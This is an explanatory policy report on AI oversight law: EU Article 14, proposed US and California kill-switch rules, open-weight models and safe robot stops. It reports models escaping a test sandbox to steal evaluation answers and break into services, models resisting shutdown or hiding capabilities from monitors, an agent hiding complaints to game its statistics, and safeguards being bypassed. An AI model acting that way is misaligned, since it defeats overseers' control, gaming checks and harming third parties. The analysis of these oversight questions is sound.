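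This approach works well for new designs, but it depends on tracing a harm to its cause. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt note that this can be difficult with agents, because the harm may come from the interaction of a model, several tools and the customer's settings. A rejected applicant may never even suspect unfair treatment. Liability is therefore more likely to influence agents that lose money or delete files, which victims notice, than agents that treat people unfairly without their knowledge.

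### Do advance limits count as oversight "in use"?

Article 14(1) requires that people can effectively oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use". A manager who sets an AI agent's limits on Monday and reads its logs on Friday is not watching when it acts on Wednesday.

Baum and colleagues argue that she is still overseeing a system in use. They divide the agent's operation into specifying the task, acting and inspecting the result, and count all three as part of the period in which the organisation is using the agent. The wording of Article 14(1) allows this reading because it refers to the period of use, not the moment of each action. The built-in constraints in Recital 73 also support it.

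*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) uses a division by time that supports the opposite view, with design decisions before operation, operational decisions during it and review afterwards. Limits that the provider sets before selling the agent clearly belong to the first stage. Limits that the manager changes every evening are harder to place, because the agent is already at work and she is responding to what it did.

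The opening post of *Article 14 at runtime* takes the strict view that overseeing an agent must produce a recorded decision on every consequential action, and it promotes a tool for doing so. Remy Wehrung replied that Article 14 should equally require companies to justify each power they give an agent, arguing that nobody supervises a bank by reading every employee's keystrokes. Henri Sirkkavaara, defending the post, answered that banks do score every transaction automatically and send the suspicious ones to a person. In the end, the two largely agreed that a company needs both the justification and the record.

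Article 14(4) is the best reason to doubt that fixed limits are enough by themselves. It requires that the overseer be able to decide "in any particular situation" to override the output, and to intervene or stop the system. If a provider supplied only fixed limits, nobody could do either. If the agent also has a stop control that halts its sub-agents, passes unusual cases to a named person and pauses before irreversible steps, the provider has a good argument that the whole arrangement complies. The draft European standard has a heading on the technical infeasibility of real-time intervention, which suggests that its drafters have considered such arrangements, though the Commission's guidelines could still be stricter.

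The oversight needed should then depend largely on the action. For a wrongly booked interview, a limit and an evening check are probably enough, because the manager can cancel the booking the next morning. If the same check shows that the agent has been misreading foreign qualifications, she can correct the instructions for tomorrow's applicants, but she can still help today's applicants only if the agent held their rejections until after the check.

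## What would the proposed AI kill-switch laws require?

When the hiring manager pressed "stop", she halted one company's agent. Politicians in Washington and Sacramento are proposing stop requirements for whole models, which can have millions of users, and some want a government to be able to order a stop.

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would put the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

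### Four required abilities

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to be able to:

- stop inference, the computation by which a model produces its outputs;
- terminate users' access to the system;
- suspend access for an account, user or "use pattern" that the company or the secretary identifies as a risk;
- shut the system down.

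A company can do all of this if it hosts the model and its customers have accounts. Every request to ChatGPT passes through servers that OpenAI owns or rents, so OpenAI can refuse one request, one customer or everyone. It can also compare requests from many customers to find suspicious patterns of use.

The list fits other products less well. If the lender in Ana's case used a large model through a single API account, suspending that account would delay every loan application. Blocking one pattern of use might let ordinary applications continue. Stopping inference would prevent the recruitment agent from choosing another step, but the phone agent's ten messages would still go out at six o'clock. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home has no account for the developer to suspend.

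The bill does not define "shut down" or explain what it involves beyond stopping inference. It evidently doesn't mean deleting the model, because a company that receives an emergency order must preserve the model's weights (its trained parameters), so the system could run again later. Unlike Article 14, the bill has no general requirement to leave the system in a safe state, though this hardly matters for a chat product.

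### Which companies would have to comply?

The bill applies to AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company that has such a system is covered only if it meets three conditions at once:

1. It operates the technology, or a system that incorporates it.
2. It makes the technology available to a third party through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism".
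3. Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

A company that offers the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt. The table applies the conditions to three products, assuming each uses a model above the $100 million threshold.

| Product | Operates it | Supplies it through an interface or hosted service | Earns $500 million from it | Covered |
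|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large developer's hosted chat product | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model used only inside its developer's company | Yes | No | No sales | Not if it is the company's only large model |
| A robot with a licensed model on board | Only if the maker runs the robots after selling them | Probably not | Possible for a large maker | Probably not |

The revenue condition could be hard to apply even to chat products. It counts revenue from "such technology" in the previous year. If that phrase means a single model, a model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, and the condition could not apply to it before 2028. Its developer might have replaced it by then. A court would probably count all of a company's large models together, since counting each one separately would exempt almost every new model.

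A company that trains a large model for its own research and sells nothing meets only the first condition, so the bill would not require it to be able to stop that model. But most large developers also sell access to other models, and the required abilities apply to "a covered technology of such covered entity". Because covered technology is defined only by computing cost, this could well include a model that the company keeps to itself. The company could reply that the second condition is about technology it makes available to others, and that the bill therefore does not apply to its internal models.

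A manufacturer might license a model, install it in a warehouse robot and sell the robot. The bill's definition of an AI system includes hardware that uses AI to operate autonomously, so the robot can qualify. But the manufacturer may not be covered, because the buyer operates the robot and a machine is not much like a programmatic interface or a hosted service. The manufacturer would come closer to being covered if it managed the robots for its customers online. The model's developer may be covered because of its other business, but have no connection to the robots that would let it stop them.

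### Provisions that adapt

The bill says the secretary must consider requiring graduated measures that match the severity and immediacy of the risk. These include slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it and shutting it down. A company could, for example, turn off a model's ability to run code but leave its translation service working.

Another measure is to move operations that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version. This is the closest the bill comes to a safe state. If a hospital uses a model to sort urgent messages, last year's version is probably better than none, provided it doesn't have the same fault. The secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

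The secretary only has to consider these measures, though. Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) describes the ability to throttle a system as a requirement, but throttling is not one of the bill's four mandatory abilities, so the bill leaves it to the secretary.

The secretary would also have to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology within 90 days, and every year after that, taking into account how companies deploy their systems and release model weights. CISA could therefore extend the rules to robot makers or developers of downloadable models without a new law. But the four required abilities would stay the same, so a robot maker would still have to show it could "terminate user access". The annual update does not include the definition of a "covered incident", the event that gives the government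 its emergency powers.

### The OpenAI incident

The sponsors present the bill partly as a response to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had attacked Hugging Face's data pipelines during internal testing. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that the models were trying to get the answer sheets for an evaluation of their hacking ability. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol as a pre-release model that had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain the test.

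The bill recognises four kinds of covered incident:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

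All four count only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion makes sense for laboratory tests because developers need to find out whether a model would resist shutdown, and they might test less if they had to report every alarming result to the government.

OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applies to the Hugging Face attack because the models were taking a structured test. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a "controlled environment", and that the models had left theirs. The government's reading is more sensible, but the words "other structured testing" weaken it, because the bill does not define them or say that such testing must be controlled. OpenAI could therefore claim that the evaluation still counted as structured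 testing after the models left the sandbox.

Even without the exclusion, the models may not have pursued an unintended goal. They were apparently trying to do well on the test, as OpenAI intended, but by means it did not want. The bill's examples of loss of control make it easier for the government to argue that the incident qualifies, because they include altering safety restrictions without authorisation and subverting a monitoring mechanism. If none of the four categories applied, the secretary could not issue an emergency order, and OpenAI would not have to send the report that the bill requires within 15 days of learning about an incident.

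The poor fit may have a simple explanation. The bill's text is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI's disclosure.

It is also unclear how much a kill switch would have helped. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Congressman Ted Lieu, states that the models roamed the internet unchecked for four days and used exposed logins to enter at least four publicly available services. Better monitoring could have saved days, but a kill switch shortens only the time between detecting a problem and shutting the system down. If detection takes 96 hours and shutdown takes one hour, cutting that hour to a minute reduces the total by about 1 per cent.

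### Emergency orders and the June 2026 suspension

Under the bill, the secretary could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a covered incident has occurred. The order must be proportionate and can include any of the four required actions. The company must notify operators and users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. CISA then verifies the company's compliance.

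A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force during that time. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The penalty for disobeying the order is up to $20 million a day, so it could reach $500 million after 25 days, which equals the yearly revenue that brings a company under the bill.

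The federal government has already caused one frontier service to shut down without such a law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by Alan Rozenshtein, explains that Anthropic shut the models down for everyone, including Americans, because it could not verify its users' nationality at scale. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

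One company controlled access to the models, so it could stop them. Stopping them only for foreigners would have required a reliable record of each user's citizenship, which an email address and a payment card don't provide. A business that connects through an API may also have thousands of people behind one account. As a result, an order aimed only at foreigners cut off every user.

The third ability in the House bill has the same weakness. An order to suspend a group of users can be only as precise as the company's information about them. Suspending a pattern of use should work better, because the company can look for the pattern in the requests. If the government worries that people are using a model to break into computer networks, a block on that activity would apply to Americans and foreigners alike and leave most customers unaffected.

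The emergency power in Lieu and Moran's bill might not have been available in June, although they cite the June suspension as a reason for the bill and call the use of export law awkward. They say the government acted because the models' hacking capabilities were so advanced. Under the bill, the secretary can issue an order only after a covered incident has happened, and a dangerous capability does not count as one unless the model conceals it or does something else on the list.

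Rozenshtein complains that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. The bill would supply part of that framework, with a standard for acting, a right of appeal and a report to Congress after each order. But it would not repeal the export-control powers, so a future administration could still use those instead, with fewer safeguards.

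### Kennedy's bill and California's report

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a simpler law, the AI Emergency Button Act. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) quotes Kennedy as saying that anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States would have to give it a kill switch. The developer, not the federal government, would decide when to use it.

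On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that such an open-ended duty could affect search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would need to add a kill switch to the software that analyses their prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected the committee as a further delay.

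Paul's question has a fairly clear answer under the House bill, which would put no duty on a doctor's practice because the practice doesn't supply the technology to others or earn $500 million from it. But the practice's prescription software might run on a covered company's model and stop working when the model does. The practice would then depend on backup measures that the secretary only has to consider.

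California's proposals go further in some respects. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a shutdown requirement, in 2024, signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order asked a state agency to advise on several changes to the law, including a "kill switch" for frontier models that an independent organisation would verify "on an ongoing basis". It also asked for a definition of safety incidents that includes loss of control and covers the incidents that large developers had recently reported. Such a definition would avoid the House bill's problem with the OpenAI attack.

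The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared two months later. Outside experts Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on it. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that companies have verified protocols for shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It also recommends independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Such testing suits internal models better than the House bill does, because a model can be dangerous before its developer has any customers.

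Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut their models down in an emergency. They would also have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours, down from 15 days now.

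| Proposal | What it would shut down | Who would act | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Very large AI systems that high-revenue companies supply through an interface or hosted service | The company, or the company on a federal order after a covered incident | Introduced in the House; not law |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Advanced AI models sold in the United States, as Kennedy describes it | The company | Fast-track request blocked in the Senate; not law |
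| California report | Large developers' models | The company first, then the state if the company refuses | Recommendations for legislation |

Neither federal bill is likely to pass this year. In mid-September, Stanciuc (2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*) found no timetable for a vote on any of the three AI bills then before Congress. Everett and Gold (2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*) described the chance to act before the November elections as essentially gone. If Congress doesn't pass the bills before its current term ends in early January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

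California may move sooner. Its legislators can propose new bills from 7 December, and Lost Coast Outpost quotes Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promising to work quickly on "real shutdown authority". The state is also using existing law to sue OpenAI, in a case its attorney general filed in November to hold the company responsible for cyberattacks by its agents.

### Arguments about the switch

Lieu and Moran argue that no law currently requires developers of the most powerful models to maintain a working way to intervene. Lieu adds that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as making financial transactions and controlling transport systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports the bill, compares a shutdown capability to the brakes that let a car go fast. He reasons that customers may trust an agent with more important work if it can be controlled. Lieu's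 office also cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability.

The June suspension complicates this case because Anthropic could already cut off access to its models, and any company that sells a hosted model can probably do the same. For these companies, the bill would mainly add the government's authority to order a cutoff and some assurance that the switch works under pressure. Semafor notes that models have already tried to resist shutdown, so a switch that relies on the model's cooperation is not enough.

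The House bill provides little assurance that a switch will work when needed. It gives CISA general powers to investigate, but the only check it specifically requires comes after a company reports that it has carried out an emergency order. It also waives the penalty for a "technical defect" that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed during an emergency might therefore escape a penalty by repairing it three weeks later. California's proposal for continuous independent verification is better because it could find the fault before an emergency.

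Critics argue that requiring a kill switch would create new dangers. The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* warns that the requirement would threaten the security of critical infrastructure and undercut American leadership in AI. The Clipper chip was a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to decode communications, and it became a standard example of the risks of built-in access. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), makes a similar argument in more dramatic terms.

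This objection is much weaker for chat products, whose operators already have central controls that an attacker could target, than for software that runs on a hospital's or a power company's own computers. If a future definition brought such software under the bill, its suppliers might have to add a remote connection, and anyone who broke into it could switch off the software for many customers at once.

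Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The House bill does identify who decides, but it is less clear about what would be shut off, because an order against "covered technology" could apply to one version of a model, every version, or all the products that other companies have built on it.

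The bill is least satisfactory on the third question. An emergency order was probably unavailable for the June models, however dangerous their capabilities, but a minor fault in a deployed product could permit one. For example, a customer-service agent might quietly close complaints to improve its statistics. Its operator did not intend that goal, so the agent's behaviour would fit the definition of a loss-of-control scenario, which has no minimum level of harm. The order would still have to be proportionate, and a sensible official would leave the matter to the company. But the company would have to report the incident to the secretary within 15 days, just as it would report a model that had sabotaged its own shutdown.

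## Can a shutdown order reach copies outside the developer's control?

Ted Lieu, one of the AI Kill Switch Act's two sponsors, says the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. He calls them "a difficult problem" because people can change a model however they like once its developer has put it on the internet (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

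A shutdown order can make a developer stop the copies it runs. To stop any other copy, the authorities have to find the person who runs it, or the company that owns the machine it runs on, and get one of them to shut it down.

### What exists after a download

The Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and released the weights on 4 November. Until then, it could have withdrawn the model from everyone. It can still close its own service, but that would not affect the copies people have already downloaded.

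Moonshot has a commercial reason to let others run its models. When it launched the previous version in July, demand exceeded its computing capacity, and it stopped taking new subscriptions after three days (Krywko 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). Once the weights are public, other companies can host the model on their own machines. The new model has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), which take up 3 terabytes at one byte each, so copies run on large servers, not on phones.

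Many copies are identical, but people also retrain a model on their own data, remove its safeguards or combine it with other software. Changing a single parameter changes a file's digital fingerprint, so a search for exact copies misses every modified one. Smaller models can also run offline. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal.

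For copies outside the developer's control, other people hold the abilities that the House bill would require of a developer. Whoever runs a copy can stop inference on it, and if they rent the machine, the cloud company can stop it too. A firm that offers a chatbot built on a downloaded model can terminate its customers' access, and its cloud company can terminate the firm's. An offline laptop has no account to close, so the only way to end access is to take the laptop away. Each person or company can shut down only the copies they control, so nobody can shut down the model as a whole.

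### California's "full shutdown"

California legislators tried to write a shutdown duty before any of these models existed. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and within eight days the law firm Benesch described it as a kill-switch bill in *California Senator Scott Wiener Introduced New Bill* (2024).

An early definition of "full shutdown", in the April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), could have covered every computer in the world. It meant ending the operation of a model and all its derivatives, including modified and unmodified copies, on any machine or storage device in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". The bill defined a person as any individual or organisation. A court might have read the definition as covering only the developer's own computers and those it rented, because it also mentioned devices "remotely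 provided by agreement". But the bill used the word "developer" elsewhere and could have used it here.

Before training began, a developer had to have the ability to shut the model down, unless the developer could reasonably rule out that the model would have a hazardous capability, even after others modified it. Developers of open-weight models objected that they could not shut down copies on other people's computers, so the duty amounted to a ban on releasing any large model for which they could not rule out such a capability.

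Building a remote switch into every copy would not have answered the objection, because anyone with the weights can run them with different software that has no switch. A switch would also have removed one of the main attractions of open weights for businesses. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists as one benefit of open weights that providers cannot change or withdraw a model that others depend on.

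Legislators narrowed SB 1047's definition of a full shutdown in stages. The European Audiovisual Observatory summarised an intermediate version in which the words "controlled by a developer" applied to derivatives but not clearly to the original model. Those words applied to both in the final text, which the California Legislature passed in August 2024. A full shutdown then meant stopping a model's training and stopping the model and any derivatives that the developer controlled. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that if a developer has released the weights, copies that other people use are outside its control and the shutdown duty does not apply to them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

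The amendment made the duty possible to perform, but open-weight developers still had to follow the rest of the bill. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, and their tests had to account for later modifications.

The bill also left no one responsible for stopping several kinds of copy. A person who retrained a model with less than $10 million of computing power would have had no duties. If a model's weights were stolen, the developer would have had to report the theft as a safety incident within 72 hours, but its shutdown ability would not have extended to the stolen copy. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check customers' identities, but only for customers using enough computing power to train a covered model, which is far more than running a finished model takes.

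The final text of SB 1047 did not define "controlled", which matters for models whose weights are not public. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) imagine a developer that licenses a private model to a mid-sized firm, which retrains it and runs it on leased machines. The licence restricts what the firm may build but gives the developer no operational control. The developer could have argued that SB 1047 did not require it to be able to stop that copy.

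### One attack, three places to run the model

A stop order addressed to the developer alone therefore misses many copies. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), starts from the incident rather than the developer. It describes possible interventions at many levels, from chips and buildings to networks and software. Each level has an owner who has the technical means to act and may have no connection to the developer. Action at each level can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

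Whoever issues an order has to work out where the incident is coming from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who is responsible for carrying it out, and how to check that it worked.

Suppose a criminal group uses an AI model to break into hospital computers and encrypt patient records for ransom. The table applies CSET's questions to three versions of this attack.

| Where the model runs | Who can act | How precisely | What else stops |
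|---|---|---|---|
| On the developer's own service | The developer | One account or one pattern of use | Nothing, if the group has its own account; a whole app, if it works through that app's account |
| Open weights on rented cloud machines | The cloud company, or network operators that block the machines' addresses | One customer's machines | Anything else that customer runs there; every other customer too, if someone disconnects the data centre |
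| Open weights on a computer kept offline | Whoever has the computer, or the police if they seize it | One computer | Everything else on that computer |

In the hosted version, the developer can cut the group off within minutes of learning which account it uses, and can watch for the same behaviour if the group opens another account.

With rented machines, the hospital's logs may contain an address that leads to the cloud company, unless the group has relayed its traffic through other computers. The cloud company can switch off the machines without knowing which model is on them, so the order does not have to name one. The difficulty is that the group can start again elsewhere. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes

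3 trillion bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 2,400 seconds = 40 minutes.

A smaller model would take less time to move. If the first cloud company refuses to act without a court order, getting a second order for the next company could easily take longer than moving the model.

Colgan and colleagues find that cutting a data centre's electricity is at best a weak fallback. In two recent cases, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. Cutting a data centre's network connections instead means contacting many private companies, and the machines stay online if even one route is missed.

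Because an offline computer cannot attack a hospital by itself, the group would have the model write the malicious program, then carry the program to a connected machine. The model would have finished its part by the time the hospital noticed, so seizing the computer would only prevent later attacks. The hospital's staff could intervene more usefully by disconnecting infected machines and restoring the records from a backup.

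### How soon open-weight models catch up

The best open-weight models are only months behind closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, so lawmakers have less reason to concentrate on hosted ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model, and Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true lag longer.

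The gap in hacking ability is wider. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry estimates that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai, is six to seven months behind the best closed models. In July, AISI ran its own tests on earlier models and estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

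By Raschka's calculation, Fable 5 had reached Ergo's present score by 9 June 2026, three days before the government suspended it. Less than five months later, Moonshot released weights that score higher, and no equivalent order could recall them. The comparison is imperfect, since officials were worried about hacking and the index measures general ability. But something similar has happened with hacking. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April so that defenders could repair software first. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind five months later, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and has an interest in this conclusion, though they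 acknowledge that defenders can also use GLM-5.3.

A switch on closed models therefore mainly gives defenders time. At present, that time is somewhere between three and seven months.

### What a law could require instead

**Duties before release.** A developer fully controls a model until it publishes the weights, and after that it can no longer prevent every misuse. SB 1047's final text relied on this period of control. A less restrictive rule could require a developer to offer a powerful model only as a hosted service for some months before publishing the weights, so that outsiders could find dangerous behaviour while the developer could still shut the model down. Moonshot offered a model this way for 12 days before release.

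Requiring the developer to train the model to refuse harmful requests would achieve little on its own. AISI got past the occasional refusals of one leading model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, by asking again a few times. People who have a model's weights can also often remove its refusal training.

Delaying or blocking a release harms people who have done nothing wrong. AISI notes that open weights let organisations keep their data private and that some safety research is impossible without them. Mozilla cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. A high threshold would spare small projects like this one, but it would not solve the problem of jurisdiction, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. An American rule could hold back Ergo and leave Kimi available to everyone. According to Mozilla, Washington debated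 a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

Duties on cloud companies and deployers suit copies on rented machines much better than duties on developers do. A cloud company bills its customer and can switch off the machines. A deployer's duty to suspend a risky system also works well when the deployer runs a downloaded model on its own servers. A bank that does so can stop the model more completely than a bank that rents a scoring service, though criminals will ignore such a duty.

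The main objection to making cloud companies enforce shutdown orders is privacy. A hospital may choose an open-weight model so that no outside company sees its patients' data, and a cloud company that had to inspect what its customers run would defeat that purpose. A narrower law could require the cloud company to verify its customers' identities, keep an emergency contact and act on a valid order, without looking at the data.

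Duties on cloud companies would also become less effective at each level of ability as models with that ability began to run on smaller machines. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year or less. If that still holds, and open-weight models on servers are three to seven months behind the frontier, cloud companies would host most open-weight copies at a given level of ability for at most about five to nine months. After that, people could run an equally capable model at home.

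Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* describes a hardware control proposed by Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley. Each data-centre chip would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. This control would not depend on anyone's cooperation during an emergency, and it would work on modified models as well as originals.

But cutting off the signal to a chip would stop everything running on it, whether a dangerous model or a hospital's booking system. A fault in the signal, or an attack on it, could do the same. The government would also be able to shut down a great deal of ordinary computing. Chips already in use do not have the feature, and Nitzberg proposed it only for data centres. On the farmer's phone, the same control would shut off the cassava model about a minute after the signal dropped, making the model useless where people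 most need it.

One option is to accept that some copies cannot be stopped. This has almost no downside for a model that recognises plant diseases. For a model that can break into hospitals' computer systems, it means strengthening the hospitals' defences instead, in the months before open-weight models can do the same. Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses in their own systems, and attackers have no remote shutdown switch to misuse.

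The weakness of this approach is that many organisations are slow to fix their software, and even prompt ones may be too late. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, so even a hospital that installed every update on the day it arrived would have been exposed.

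## When is stopping a robot or device unsafe?

A warehouse robot is easier to stop than a downloaded model, which a stop order may never reach. People are near the robot, and it may have a stop button. But if the robot needs power to stay upright, pressing the button can make it fall and hurt someone.

### The emergency stop on ordinary machines

ISO 13850, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for such buttons, requires a stop function that a person can trigger with a single action and that overrides whatever else the machine is doing (ISO, 2015). The machine must stop "in an appropriate manner", without creating additional hazards or needing further help from anyone. It must then stay stopped until a person resets it, and the reset itself must not restart the machine.

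The standard also requires a design that lets a person press the button without considering what the stop will do. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller has no time to wonder whether stopping the machine will make things worse. The designer therefore has to work out beforehand what a safe stop is.

A second standard, IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical equipment of machines and divides stops into three categories, which Schneider Electric summarises:

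- Category 0 immediately cuts power to the actuators, the motors and other parts that produce movement.
- Category 1 keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled stop, then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

The machine's risk assessment determines which of these it needs. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, categories 0 and 1 are suitable for emergency shutdown, but category 2 is not. On robot arms from Universal Robots, the emergency button triggers a category 1 stop, while a person walking through a light curtain triggers a category 2 stop, in which the arm stands still under monitoring with its power on. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025, also distinguishes emergency stops from protective stops like the one triggered by the light curtain.

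Cutting the power works for a conveyor because friction soon halts the belt and the boxes stay where they are. A robot arm is harder to stop because gravity pulls it down, so manufacturers fit brakes that close when the power fails. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that in a category 0 stop, each joint brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its programmed path. The arm cannot topple because its base is bolted down.

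Some factory machines need power even after they stop. For example, a magnetic chuck can use an electromagnet to hold a piece of steel while a machine works on it. If the magnet loses power too early, the steel may fly off. ISO 13850 therefore notes that chucks and braking devices may have to keep running during an emergency stop.

### A robot that needs power to stand

Suppose a self-balancing humanoid robot has a mass of 70 kg and its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor. If someone cuts the power and the centre of mass drops to the floor, the fall releases

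70 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.9 m ≈ 620 joules,

about as much as a 25 kg sack of cement dropped from 2.5 m. The true figure is a little lower, because the centre of mass of a robot lying down is still some centimetres above the floor.

People nearby have little time to get out of the way of a falling robot. If its knees fold, it drops roughly as fast as an object in free fall, which takes 0.43 seconds to fall 0.9 m. If it topples stiffly from a lean of five degrees, the fall takes about 1.3 seconds. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, written by a supplier to the industry, warns that such a fall could be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop.

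ISO 13850 does not require an emergency stop on machines where it would not reduce the risk, and the maker of a humanoid might claim this exemption. The claim would be weak if the robot could kneel before losing power, which is a category 1 stop. The table compares four possible responses to the emergency stop button.

| Response | Power needed | Software that must still work | What can go wrong |
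|---|---|---|---|
| Cut power at once | None | None | The robot falls |
| Damp the joints, so that they resist movement | Little, depending on the motors | Simple motor control | The robot sinks onto whatever is below it, and a two-legged one may topple |
| Stand still | Power for as long as it stands | Balance control and its sensors | A push, a fault or an empty battery brings it down |
| Kneel or sit, then cut power | Enough for a few seconds | Balance control and a planned movement | The floor may not be clear, or the robot may be carrying something |

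Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency stop procedures* describes the second response in a legged robot, the RBQ. Its emergency button puts every joint into "High Damping", so the robot resists outside forces but does not respond to movement commands. According to the manual, users should assume a stopping distance of up to about a metre on flat ground and more on slopes. Damping works best for a robot with four legs and a low body. It would slow a humanoid's fall but not control its direction.

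Standing still can also be dangerous. If the robot has closed its hand around a worker's wrist, freezing keeps the worker trapped. ISO 13850 requires that an emergency stop not impair other protective functions, and gives the release of trapped people as an example.

Kneeling takes little energy. If it takes three seconds at 1 kilowatt, the robot needs 3,000 joules, or less than one watt-hour. A phone battery stores about fifteen times as much, though it could not deliver the energy that fast. A small backup supply could therefore power the kneel if the main battery failed. A fault in the balance software is harder to handle, because the robot needs that software to get down safely. The robot would need a second, simpler controller that still works when the first one fails.

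Synapticon's *Safety for Humanoid Robots*, a white paper for its own product, proposes that humanoids use active stabilisation and limited motion instead of simply stopping, even if the power fails. Practice may be well behind such proposals. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* quotes an industry specialist who complains that humanoids lack even the "easy big red button" that stops other robots.

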